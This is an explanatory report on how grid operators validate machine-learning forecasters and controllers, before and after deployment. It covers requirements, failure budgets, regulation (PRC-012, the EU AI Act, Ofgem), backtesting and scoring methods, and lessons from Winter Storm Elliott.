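# Validating machine learning controllers in electric grid operations before and after deployment

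## How a power grid is run and where machine learning enters

Grid operators validate a machine learning tool by gathering evidence that it does its job safely, both before they rely on it and for as long as it stays in service. Some of these tools forecast demand or the output of wind and solar farms. Others recommend or carry out the actions that keep a grid in balance, and a few work inside the equipment that disconnects a faulty line. A *learned component* is any tool whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. A *learned controller* is a learned component that chooses or recommends actions on the grid rather than only forecasting. How much proof a learned component needs depends a good deal on how long people have to catch its mistakes, which on a power grid ranges from a day down to a few thousandths of a second.

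### Keeping supply and demand equal

A grid carries power from generators to homes and factories and stores almost none of it. Production therefore has to equal consumption at every moment, and a steady frequency of 50 hertz shows that it does (Swissgrid, 2026). In North America, the frequency is 60 hertz. Swissgrid is Switzerland's *system operator*, the organisation that keeps a region's grid balanced and within its limits. The people on shift there are the *control-room operators*.

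Frequency works as a gauge because large generators spin in step with it. When a power station fails, the remaining machines make up the missing power out of their own rotation for a moment, and so they slow down. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

ΔP × f₀ / (2E) hertz per second,

where ΔP is the lost power, f₀ the normal frequency and E the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Take a made-up grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that loses a 1-gigawatt station. Its frequency falls at 50/300, or about 0.17 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 hertz in six seconds, and at 49 hertz the grids of continental Europe start cutting off customers automatically. Wind and solar farms mostly connect through power electronics and add little rotation, so E shrinks as they replace older plants, and the six seconds shrink with it.

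The first response to an imbalance on the grid is automatic, because it has to come faster than control room operators can act. It draws on *reserve*, which is generation or demand held ready to correct the imbalance. According to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a slide deck from an association of grid engineers, primary controls act by themselves within seconds when a measurement crosses a threshold. Secondary and tertiary controls follow over minutes and often involve manual action. Swissgrid buys three kinds of reserve and uses them one after another when a large plant fails, so that some is always left for a second accident, according to its *Swiss control power markets*. If these reserves fall short, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators then rebalance the system by hand, which frees the automatic reserves for the next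 event, according to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Abnormal Operations* (2025).

### From the day before to the last millisecond

Grid operators do most of their work in advance. The day before, they forecast demand, wind and sunshine, check which plants and lines will be out for maintenance, make sure enough plants will be running, and decide how much reserve to hold. Some of these decisions must be made early because a large thermal plant can take hours to start. Operators repeat these steps through the day with newer forecasts. Close to real time, they adjust the output of generators and batteries every few minutes, which is called *dispatch*.

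Besides balancing supply and demand, operators must keep the power on each line within its limit. They also follow the rule of *N-1 security*, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 1,000 megawatts, feed a city. If one failed, the other would have to take the whole load, so the operator may send only 1,000 megawatts over the pair. Each possible loss is a *contingency*. To check one, software runs a *power flow*, which calculates voltages and line loadings for a given pattern of generation, demand and switching, with the lost item removed. North American operators must run these checks every 30 minutes as part of a real-time reliability assessment, according to a report by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. If a check shows that a loss would cause an overload, operators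 must act even though nothing has failed yet.

Operators can move power onto other lines by shifting generation from one place to another, which costs money. They can also do it for almost nothing by changing the *topology*, meaning which switches in the substations are open and which are closed. Choosing a good topology is hard because 20 switches allow 2²⁰ arrangements, just over a million, and every candidate needs its own contingency checks. Planners settle some switching a day ahead, but in real time operators may have only a few minutes to choose.

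Voltage needs separate attention because it varies from place to place, while frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid. Voltage must stay within a set range everywhere, since low voltage can lead to collapse and high voltage damages equipment. Regulators on generators correct deviations within seconds. Operators change the regulators' targets, switch capacitors and adjust transformers over minutes.

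*Protection* is the fastest layer. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit, a *protection relay* automatically detects the fault and opens the circuit breakers around it, typically in about a tenth of a second on high-voltage lines.

| Time allowed | Task | Who or what acts | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day to an hour | Scheduling plants, setting reserve | Operators, planning and market software | Forecasters |
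| Minutes | Dispatch, N-1 checks, switching, voltage targets | Operators with software | Short-range forecasters; dispatch and voltage controllers |
| Seconds | Frequency response, voltage regulation | Automatic controls at the plant | Voltage and plant controllers |
| Milliseconds to a second | Clearing faults, reconnecting lines | Protection relays | Protection functions |

### How far the three families have come

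Forecasters are much further along than the other two. In 2021, NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, began a project with the non-profit developer Open Climate Fix to predict solar output from satellite images and weather data. The project's closing report, NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), gives the average error of NESO's 2021 method as 650 megawatts. The project's first models reduced the error to 233 megawatts for forecasts up to two hours ahead, and a later model reduced it to 190. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* describes the service as fully operational, with availability above 99.5%. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reported that control-room staff use the service when they decide how much reserve to buy.

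The tool's benefits are less firmly established than its use. The saving of £30 million a year reported by pv magazine is the developer's own figure. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* also reports that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as its predecessors, which is the ratio of 650 to 233. That figure appears to come from testing early models on past data, not from measurements in the control room.

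Other system operators also use machine learning to make forecasts. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's demand, has two models, described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, uses forecasts to set how much reserve the market must provide. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) describes the models, which predict the grid's total uncertainty, from forecast errors to generator outages. MISO already uses this method in production for one product, Short-Term Reserve, and is extending it to others. An error in such a forecast leads directly to too much or too little reserve.

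Learned controllers are much rarer. Swissgrid has one in service that activates balancing energy. In its 2025 review, ERCOT listed machine learning for real-time optimisation only as a potential use. The attraction is speed, because finding a low-cost dispatch within N-1 limits takes so much computation that ERCOT has to restrict how many cases it studies in real time. NESO plans to bring machine learning into dispatch decisions in a future control room through its *Volta programme*. International evidence is similar, if a little dated. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from a working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, drew on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. The group picked five use cases for their maturity and the sector's interest: renewable forecasting,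 assessment of grid stability, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. Of these, only congestion management is mainly about choosing actions on the grid.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that distrust of uneven results and results nobody can audit is part of what holds back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

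The clearest example of machine learning inside protection equipment is a small neural network in a commercial relay, described in *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection and Control* (2023), by engineers on PSRC, the relaying committee of the professional society IEEE. When one of a line's three conductors faults to ground, the relay opens that conductor at both ends, waits, usually for less than a second, and reconnects it. During the wait, the two healthy conductors sometimes keep a weaker *secondary arc* burning. If the relay reconnects while the arc persists, the fault returns and the whole line trips. The network classifies the voltage on the open conductor as arc or no arc. In one recorded case, knowing when the arc had died would have allowed a wait of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2.

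This network's result is one weighted vote alongside those of conventional methods based on harmonics and voltage angles, so the relay may still detect what the network misses. PSRC is wary of going further. Its engineers object to replacing proven physics-based methods without clear justification, even where those methods occasionally fail. They also note that the required reliability is already high, since a scheme that succeeded 99.9% of the time would still produce dozens of wrong or missing operations every day if a major grid adopted it widely.

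### Who decides

The same component can be harmless or dangerous depending on how its output is used. NERC, which writes North America's mandatory reliability standards (FERC, *Reliability Primer*, 2024), distinguished three modes of operation in a November 2024 white paper: decision support, co-pilot and active control.

In decision support, the machine learning component supplies information and a person decides what to do. In NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, for example, models predict how much reserve the next day will need, and a dashboard shows control engineers the prediction and how much each input contributed to it.

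A co-pilot proposes specific actions, and a person accepts or rejects them. ERCOT has sketched a co-pilot in which a language model would read grid measurements and recommend emergency steps such as disconnecting load, but it is still only an idea. Both of these modes are *advisory* because a person decides.

In active control, the component acts on the grid, with or without a person's approval. The Swiss balancing tool is an example. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes fully automatic activation while staff keep an overview of the grid.

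The time available limits the choice of mode. An engineer has hours to question a day-ahead reserve figure. A relay function must work too quickly for an engineer to act on its advice, so the engineers responsible for it have to resolve their doubts before it goes into service or combine it with other criteria, as the arc detector's designers did.

### Verification, validation and monitoring

People often confuse verification, validation and monitoring in conversation, but each requires different evidence. Verification establishes that a component meets its specification, validation that it does its job in real conditions, and monitoring that it continues to do so.

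For a solar forecast, verification might mean checking that the average error is below an agreed number of megawatts, that a new forecast arrives every five minutes, and that the service meets a stated availability. Measuring the error is complicated because the actual solar output is itself estimated. NESO found that the national solar total from its reference service did not equal the sum of the service's regional figures, so its developers built a separate national model.

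A forecast can pass verification and still fail validation, because operators hold reserve for days with large forecast errors, and average accuracy is a poor measure of those. In the NESO project, adding sets of alternative weather forecasts improved average accuracy by 5% and cut large errors by up to 12%. The cut in large errors matters more when buying reserve. Full validation would also have to show that the control room can hold less reserve with the new forecast without increasing risk.

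Monitoring is necessary because the grid and its data keep changing. During the NESO project, the reference service redrew its regions, and the team spent considerable time updating the data to match. Some code also broke on a leap day. *Distribution shift* is a change that makes live conditions differ from those in the training and test data. New solar farms, new kinds of demand and unusual weather can cause it even when the software has no faults.

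The usual order of work goes from cheap tests that cannot hurt the grid to expensive ones that could:

1. Set requirements, including the *operating envelope* (the range of conditions in which operators may use the component) and the *fallback*, the conventional method or manual procedure that takes over outside it.
2. Run a *backtest*, a test on past data that uses only what was known at the time. For a forecaster this carries much of the weight, because a forecast does not change the weather.
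3. Test controllers in simulation. Their actions alter the grid they respond to, and a recording cannot show what would have happened after a different action.
4. Connect real equipment to a real-time simulation of the grid, in a *hardware-in-the-loop test*. Delays, noise and device limits show up here.
5. Run the component in *shadow mode*, on live data beside the operators, recording its outputs without acting on them.
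6. Build checks that examine each proposed action before it reaches the grid.
7. Hand over control in stages, starting with advice.
8. Monitor the component in service, investigate incidents, and retrain when performance slips. A retrained model is a new component, and it goes back to step 2.

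## Setting what a learned component must be shown to do

The owner of a learned component should write down what the component must be shown to do before testing begins, because developers who choose the pass marks after seeing the results can usually find some that their model meets. Grid companies do not reliably take this step. Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, surveyed about 110 people who build or use machine learning for grid operation, just over half of them at system operators and utilities. Half of the respondents described isolated prototypes in separate departments with no common plan.

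### What the document contains

A usable requirements document has seven entries: function, authority, worst credible consequence, operating envelope, fallback, baseline and pass criteria.

The function should be specific enough that a test could show the component failing to perform it. A test can check whether a component keeps every monitored voltage between 95% and 105% of nominal, but "improve voltage management" is too vague to test.

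Authority covers which equipment the component may adjust, by how much and how often, and whether a person approves each change. Restricting authority often increases safety more than improving the model does, because a component without the ability to open power lines can't black out a town by opening the wrong one.

To find the worst credible consequence, engineers run a power flow that assumes the component does the most harmful thing its authority allows, at the worst moment in its operating envelope. They need to do this separately for wrong, late and missing outputs. A late output can do more harm than a missing one because it is based on conditions that have since changed.

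The envelope should consist of conditions that software can check from live measurements, such as a range of demand or a number of lines out of service. A narrow envelope makes every later test easier to pass, but it returns control to human operators in the hardest hours. The document should therefore state what share of the year the envelope must cover.

The fallback has to work even when the component's own data feed or computer has failed. *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025), from Great Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, reports that participants in the regulator's AI forum wanted "kill-switches". A kill-switch only stops the component, so the document also has to name what takes over.

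The baseline is how well the current operators perform with their current software, over the same hours and on the same data. Cremer and colleagues also recommend building a simple model first, to show how much a complicated one adds. They would keep evaluation separate from model development so that the tests do not become biased towards one design. In their roadmap, a component that misses its requirements at a review gate goes back to an earlier stage of development.

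### A voltage controller that acts every five minutes

A hypothetical region of a 230-kilovolt grid has 40 substations. Its operators choose the voltage targets of six generators and switch twelve capacitor banks by hand. The owner wants a learned controller to do both. The numbers are illustrative, but the owner of a real grid could derive its own in the same way.

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
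| Function | Every five minutes, choose generator voltage targets and capacitor positions that keep all monitored voltages between 95% and 105% of normal now, and between 90% and 110% after the loss of any single item. Within those limits, reduce energy losses. |
| Authority | Acts by itself. Each cycle it may switch one capacitor bank and move generator targets by up to 1%. It has no control over lines, customers or the power that generators produce. Operators see every move and can reverse it or switch the controller off. |
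| Worst credible consequence | Wrong output: N-1 security lost at once on a winter evening. Missing output: N-1 security lost after about 20 minutes of rising demand. Late output: as for a wrong one. |
| Operating envelope | Demand of 3,000 to 6,500 megawatts, at least four of the six generators running, no more than two lines out, and valid readings from at least 38 substations. These conditions must hold for 95% of the year. |
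| Fallback | Generators hold preset voltage targets and operators switch capacitors by hand. It takes over after two missed outputs in a row, or at once when conditions leave the envelope. |
| Baseline | Last year, operators had at least one voltage out of range in 0.2% of five-minute intervals, or about 210 intervals, and switched capacitors 14 times a day. |
| Pass criteria | Voltage out of range in no more than 0.2% of intervals, including in the 5% of hours with the highest demand. At most one dangerous decision in 5,300. Energy losses at least 2% below the baseline. No more than 14 capacitor switchings a day. An answer within 30 seconds in 99.9% of cycles; software discards anything later. |

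The consequences come from simple arithmetic, which a full power flow study would then refine. Switching a capacitor bank changes the local voltage by roughly

ΔV ≈ Q / S,

where Q is the size of the bank and S is the short-circuit strength of the grid at that substation, a measure of how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage there. A bank of 50 megavolt-amperes at a substation with a strength of 2,500 moves the voltage by 2%. Lowering the generator targets by 1% at the same moment makes it 3%.

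Suppose the voltage at the weakest substation is 97% on a winter evening, and losing one particular line would lower it by 5 points. The grid is N-1 secure because the voltage would still be 92%, above the 90% limit. One wrong action lowers the voltage to 94%. That looks like a minor deviation on an operator's screen, but losing the line would now take the voltage to 89%. Two more wrong actions would lower it from 94% to 88% within ten minutes, even with no line lost.

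Missing outputs cause harm more slowly. If rising demand lowers the voltage by half a percentage point every five minutes, the weakest substation reaches 95% after 20 minutes, and below that the grid is no longer N-1 secure. If the fallback starts after two missed outputs, ten minutes have passed and the operators have ten left.

If the controller could either switch a capacitor or move generator targets in a cycle, but not both, a single wrong action would take away only 2 points and leave the grid just inside the rule. The owner would gain that margin before running any test, but the controller would respond more slowly when demand climbs quickly. The formula holds only for small changes on a grid with some strength to spare. Close to voltage collapse, the same capacitor moves the voltage much further, so engineers should repeat the study for the most stressed states in the envelope.

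### Authority and time to correct

The limit of one dangerous decision in 5,300 comes from a budget. Here a decision counts as dangerous only if carrying it out would break N-1 security. Suppose that the owner will tolerate one occasion in ten years on which the controller leaves the grid without N-1 security for more than five minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so the expected number of such occasions in a year is

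105,120 × p × c × h,

where p is the share of decisions that are dangerous, c the share of those that an automatic action check lets through, and h the share of the remainder that people fail to stop or undo within five minutes. The product must not exceed 0.1. The values of c and h in the table are assumptions.

| Authority | Check misses (c) | People miss (h) | Dangerous decisions allowed (p) |
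|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Acts alone, and a person can undo it in time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Acts alone, and nobody can react in time | 1 in 100 | all | 1 in 10,500 |
| Acts alone, with no action check | all | all | 1 in 1.05 million |

The model's allowable error rate falls tenfold when it moves from giving advice to acting without supervision, and another hundredfold if the action check is removed. Showing an error rate of one in a million takes about three million decisions without an error, which is too many for a live trial.

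The multiplication is accurate only to the extent that the three layers fail independently. A stuck voltage sensor can give the model, the check and the operator's screen the same wrong reading, and then c and h are both close to one. Owners can reduce the problem by giving the action check its own measurements. They can estimate h by inserting wrong recommendations in an operator training simulator, though operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

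In its November 2024 white paper, NERC took the position that the operator should have the final say. If a controller acts every five minutes, operators can in principle approve each action, but that would mean 288 approvals a day, and someone who has agreed with the last thousand recommendations may not study the next one closely. If a component acts within a second, operators can have the final say only by setting its limits beforehand and being able to switch it off.

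NERC's hopes for the technology are in tension with this position. In its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, NERC suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Less experienced operators are also less likely to recognise a bad recommendation, so h would rise. NERC named voltage control and self-adjusting protection settings as possible uses, but it took these ideas from public material, some of it written by AI, and had not yet assessed them.

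### North America's rule for automatic schemes

The closest thing to a mandatory requirements document in North America is the reliability standard for *remedial action schemes*. These are automatic schemes that watch for particular conditions and correct them, for example by disconnecting a power station when it loses one of the two lines that carry its output. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the text of the standard, PRC-012-2. The US energy regulator approved it in September 2017 through FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). After the 36-month wait set in NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2*, it took effect at the start of 2021. It imposes these duties:

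- Before a new or functionally modified scheme goes into service, its owner must send the design and supporting studies to the *reliability coordinator*, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review them. The owner must resolve every reliability issue that the coordinator raises before switching the scheme on.
- At least every five years, the planning coordinator must check that the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and does not interfere with other schemes.
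- Within 120 days of each operation, or of a failure to operate when expected, the owner must help analyse whether the scheme responded as designed and whether it caused any harm. If the analysis finds a deficiency, a corrective plan is due within six months.
- At least every six years, the owner must take part in a functional test of the scheme.

The standard also contains a consequence test similar to the one in the voltage example. If a single part malfunctions and the scheme operates by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or voltages outside their limits. Schemes that could not cause or contribute to a wide-area failure count as *limited impact*. They are exempt from parts of this test, and their owners need to run a functional test only once every twelve years. Older rules in western North America set numerical limits for a similar category,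 and NERC initially accepted schemes in that category as limited impact. Under those rules, a scheme's failure had to cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of demand and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation, among other conditions.

A learned controller falls under this standard only if it meets the definition of a remedial action scheme. According to NERC (2014), such a scheme detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action, such as tripping generation, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the grid. NERC sought a narrower definition because it feared that people could read the old wording as covering ordinary voltage regulators and capacitor controls, and FERC (2015) approved the revision. The definition now exempts several kinds of equipment, including generator voltage regulators and controllers that remotely switch capacitors to regulate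 voltage where a person would otherwise do it.

The five-minute voltage controller therefore most likely falls outside PRC-012, even though it acts without approval and can cause the grid to lose N-1 security. A learned controller that disconnected customers or opened lines after a fault would be much closer to the definition, though its owner could argue that a model trained to respond to whatever it observes does not detect "predetermined" conditions. The argument seems weak when the component does the same job as a conventional scheme, but the wording does not rule it out.

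If a learned controller did come under the standard, two of the duties would be hard to apply. First, the reviewer has to verify that the scheme's logic links the right actions to the right conditions. An engineer can read hand-written logic and trace each case, but can only sample a neural network's behaviour. Second, a functional modification needs a fresh review. This includes any change to a scheme's logic beyond correcting errors, but not moving a trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts. Retraining can change all of a model's responses at once, so it is more like changing the logic than moving a trigger. A review may take four months, so an owner could not retrain every month.

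### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, on *high-risk* systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Providers of such systems must, among other things, manage risks, use data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance are late.

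The same amendment rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Whether the voltage controller counts as high-risk depends on the consequence study. Holding voltages within limits protects equipment, and a serious voltage error could contribute to a blackout, so describing the controller as an optimiser that reduces energy losses may not be enough to keep it outside the category. The owner has a fair case for staying outside it if they can show that the action check, the local regulators and the fallback contain every credible error. Without that evidence, the owner would do better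 to assume that the high-risk duties apply.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the critical infrastructure category in the Commission's draft guidance as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that a system must meet together. But the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that having a person involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on its intended purpose. An advisory version of the voltage controller would thus be in the same class as one that acts alone, although the failure budget sets a requirement five times less strict for its model. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make clear that the guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

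Under the amended Act, the duties apply to controllers that enter service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The article includes no test for whether retraining on new data is such a change. This gives utilities an incentive to install a controller early and then leave the model unchanged, which is poor practice on a grid that keeps changing.

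### Guidance without legal force

The main AI document for Great Britain's energy sector, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), is advice that Ofgem describes as good practice and encourages companies to adopt. It covers governance, risk assessment and staff competence, and its second version, published on 13 May 2026, adds a practice on explainability. The sector's general rules are still binding. In *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026), published in August, Ofgem reminded participants that they must make sure their uses of AI comply with applicable rules and laws.

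The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a use needs it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and ways of failing safely. This advice is also voluntary. It is most useful for the fallback and authority entries of a requirements document, and does not help in setting the pass marks.

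Neither the binding rules nor the advice sets an acceptable failure rate. PRC-012 comes closest, because it limits what a single malfunction may do to the grid, but it does not limit how often malfunctions may happen. The EU Act will require providers to test high-risk systems against probability thresholds fixed in advance, but it lets the providers choose the thresholds. These texts also do not specify how much of the year an envelope must cover or which baseline a controller has to beat. In the voltage example, the owner chose the figure of one event in ten years, and none of these texts requires an outside body to agree to it.

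### Whether grids need rules written for AI

Ofgem (2024) initially reported, in its call for input, that existing regulation looked adequate to capture the use of AI, though it saw value in guidance. The reasoning is that reliability rules govern results. A system operator that lets voltages leave their limits is in breach whether a neural network or an engineer caused it, so the operator already has a strong reason to test the network. Separate standards cover the validation of the grid models used in such tests.

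Energy companies add that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Their trade association, Energy UK (2025), responded to Ofgem's draft guidance by questioning whether the recommended practices came from industry experience. It asked Ofgem to replace phrases such as "should be" with "could be", and cited the expectation that each company appoint an AI officer as an example of guidance that was too prescriptive. Energy UK represents the companies that would pay to follow the guidance, but its point about experience is fair for learned controllers because so few are in service.

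One argument for new rules is that results rarely expose a bad controller. With a good action check and alert operators, the voltage controller could make a dangerous decision every thousand cycles for years without a visible breach, until a sensor fault defeated all the layers at once. NERC has already accepted this reasoning for conventional schemes. Rules on results existed before PRC-012, but NERC still required an independent review before service. It explained that a scheme can bring risks its owner does not see, and that an outside reviewer is less likely to have a conflict of interest. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a model whose logic nobody can read. Yet the voltage controller could probably go live in North America without such a review. In the EU it might also fall outside the high-risk duties, and in Britain the AI guidance is voluntary. In June 2026 Ofgem asked companies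 how they establish "appropriate confidence" in AI systems and whether they need more guidance, as SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026) reported.

A narrow change to existing rules seems better supported than a new body of AI law. Regulators could extend the independent review in PRC-012 to any learned controller that acts without approval, whatever equipment it controls, and require the owner to declare a failure rate, an operating envelope and a fallback for the reviewer to challenge. The main obstacle is that reviewing every retrained version would keep the models from being updated. The reviewer would instead have to approve the retraining procedure and the tests that each version must pass, which would work only if an inadequate controller were unlikely to pass those tests by chance.

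## Testing forecasters on past data

A weak forecaster can pass a test on past data by luck, or because it was given information that nobody had at the time of the forecast. Most of the work in this kind of test, called a backtest, goes into keeping that information out.

### Replaying the past

Suppose a system operator has hourly records from 2021 onwards and wants to replace the model it uses to forecast the next day's demand. The new model's owner trains several candidates on 2021 to 2024, uses 2025 to choose among them, and scores the winner once on 2026. If the owner instead assigned hours to training and testing at random, a model could be trained on 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. of one afternoon and tested on 3 p.m., where it would only have to interpolate. Scoring every candidate on 2026 and keeping the best would also make the test unreliable, because the winner's score would be partly due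 to luck.

A single test year contains only one winter. Owners can test on more months from the same records by moving the split forward in time. They train on data up to the end of January, forecast February, add February to the training data, forecast March, and so on. This also imitates how staff retrain a model in service. ERCOT retrains its models of battery charge and flexible demand at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours, and it keeps the data in time order when it splits them into training and test sets.

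Every input has to be the version that existed at 10 a.m. on the day the forecast would have been made. The usual mistake is to give the model the recorded temperature instead of the forecast temperature. If each degree of cold adds 800 megawatts of demand and the day-ahead temperature forecast is typically 1.5 degrees out, the weather alone causes an error of about 1,200 megawatts, and a test on recorded temperatures would miss all of it. The owner therefore needs an archive of past weather forecasts, although a forecast archived in 2021 is probably worse than one the model would receive today, because weather services improve their models. Meter readings that companies correct weeks later and solar farms that register late can also give the model information that was not available at the time. The test should include hours in which a data feed failed, because the model will have to handle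 such failures in service.

The baseline is the forecast that control-room operators currently use, at the same lead time and including any manual corrections. In California, operators raised the demand forecast for the hour ending at 7 p.m. by an average of about 1,400 megawatts in the 15-minute market in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) by the independent market monitor at CAISO, the state's system operator. An owner who compared a new model only with the uncorrected software forecast could not tell whether the model would improve on the forecast operators use now.

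### Choosing a score

The commonest score is the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the miss with its sign ignored. Take two demand forecasters over 1,000 hours, and assume that every error is an underestimate. Forecaster A is always 500 megawatts short. Forecaster B is 400 megawatts short in 990 hours and 6,000 megawatts short in the other ten. B's mean absolute error is

(990 × 400 + 10 × 6,000) / 1,000 = 456 megawatts,

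so B wins on this score. The operator holds 3,000 megawatts of reserve.

| Over 1,000 hours | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 500 MW | 456 MW |
| Root-mean-square error | 500 MW | 720 MW |
| Hours in which the error exceeds the reserve | 0 | 10 |
| Energy that the reserve cannot supply | 0 | 30,000 MWh |

The root-mean-square error squares each miss before averaging and then takes the square root, so large misses count for more and A has the lower error. But it is still a single average, and an operator choosing between these two forecasters needs the bottom half of the table.

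*Percentage error* divides each miss by the actual value. If demand in the example is 40,000 megawatts, B's mean percentage error is about 1.1%. The measure lets people compare grids of different sizes, but small misses produce very large percentages when the actual value is close to zero, as solar output is at dawn. Solar forecasters often divide by installed capacity instead, which makes errors look smaller because solar farms seldom run at full output.

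Reserve decisions depend on how wrong a forecast could be, so some models predict a *quantile*, a level that the outcome should stay below a stated share of the time. The score for such a forecast is the *pinball loss*. For a quantile q, a forecast F and an outcome y, the loss is

- q × (y − F) when the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − q) × (F − y) when it is below.

The pinball loss scores forecasts of a chosen quantile q, and lower scores are better. With q at 0.975, a forecast that is 100 megawatts too low scores 97.5 and one that is 100 megawatts too high scores 2.5. Over many hours, forecasting the true 97.5th percentile gives the lowest average score, so a forecaster has little to gain by reporting a different value.

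Suppose the operator wants enough reserve to cover forecaster B's errors 99.5% of the time. A constant reserve of 3,000 megawatts has an average pinball loss of 42.7, compared with 27.7 for a constant 6,000 megawatts. The larger reserve scores better even though it is far too big in 990 of the 1,000 hours, because at this quantile the loss weights a megawatt of shortage 199 times as heavily as a megawatt of surplus. The choice of q sets this ratio, so the operator must decide whether a real shortage costs 199 times as much as spare reserve.

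*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A 3,000-megawatt reserve covers B's errors in 99% of hours, so it would exactly meet a 99% target, but each of its ten misses would still be 3,000 megawatts. Evaluators need to report coverage alongside the average size of the misses and the average amount of reserve, since anyone can reach 100% by making the range wide enough.

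Chance affects coverage more than people expect. A perfectly calibrated 97.5% forecast should miss about 25 times in 1,000 hours, and if the hours were independent, anything from 15 to 35 misses would be unremarkable. In practice, errors come in runs. In *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, a study for CAISO's market monitor, Jeong (2023) found a correlation of 0.78 between errors in consecutive quarter-hours. A thousand hours therefore contain far fewer than a thousand independent trials, so the plausible range of misses is wider than 15 to 35.

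### Extreme days and Winter Storm Elliott

Extreme days need their own scores, and the owner should pick the days before seeing any results. Good criteria include the coldest and hottest 2% of days, public holidays, and days with the fastest evening rises in demand. Picking the days on which the existing forecast did worst would bias the comparison towards the new one, because almost any other forecast would look better on those days.

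Winter Storm Elliott shows how an annual average can hide a large error on a single day. The storm reached the eastern United States on 23 December 2022, the Friday before Christmas. In the area run by PJM, the system operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, the temperature fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit (16 Celsius) in twelve hours. PJM's forecast of that day's peak demand was about 8% too low. If a forecaster is normally off by 2%, one such day raises its average error for the year to only about 2.02%. Training data from before the storm would have included plenty of cold days and plenty of holidays, but hardly any cold holidays.

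The demand forecast was only part of the problem. According to the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, about 90,500 megawatts of generation was unavailable across the eastern grid at the worst point, much of it because equipment froze or gas did not arrive. Operators in the south-east disconnected more than 5,400 megawatts of customer demand. A reserve model with excellent backtest results on demand, wind and solar errors could still have failed that night if it left out generator failures, which the same cold was causing.

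The inquiry urged operators to improve their short-term demand forecasts for extreme cold. A revised NERC standard that took effect in 2024 requires each balancing authority to have a process for identifying such periods, setting a reserve margin that takes account of how generators performed in earlier cold spells, and forecasting demand hourly for five days ahead. NERC drafted these requirements largely because of the February 2021 storm in Texas, and Elliott showed the need for them again. Backtests should therefore score demand and generator outages together on the same cold days.

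Recent data will include few storm days for testing a forecaster. Owners can run the model on temperatures from older storms, but demand has changed since then, so no record shows what today's demand would be in that weather. Engineers can judge only whether the forecast is plausible.

### Tests in Texas and the PJM region

In a typical week for which ERCOT published errors, its forecast of large flexible demand was off by an average of 185 megawatts, or 6.6%. Between 4 and 7 p.m., when solar output is falling, the average error was 449 megawatts, or 16%, and those three hours accounted for about 30% of the total error. The battery forecast was more accurate in the evening, with an error of 4.3% compared with 6.2% over the whole week.

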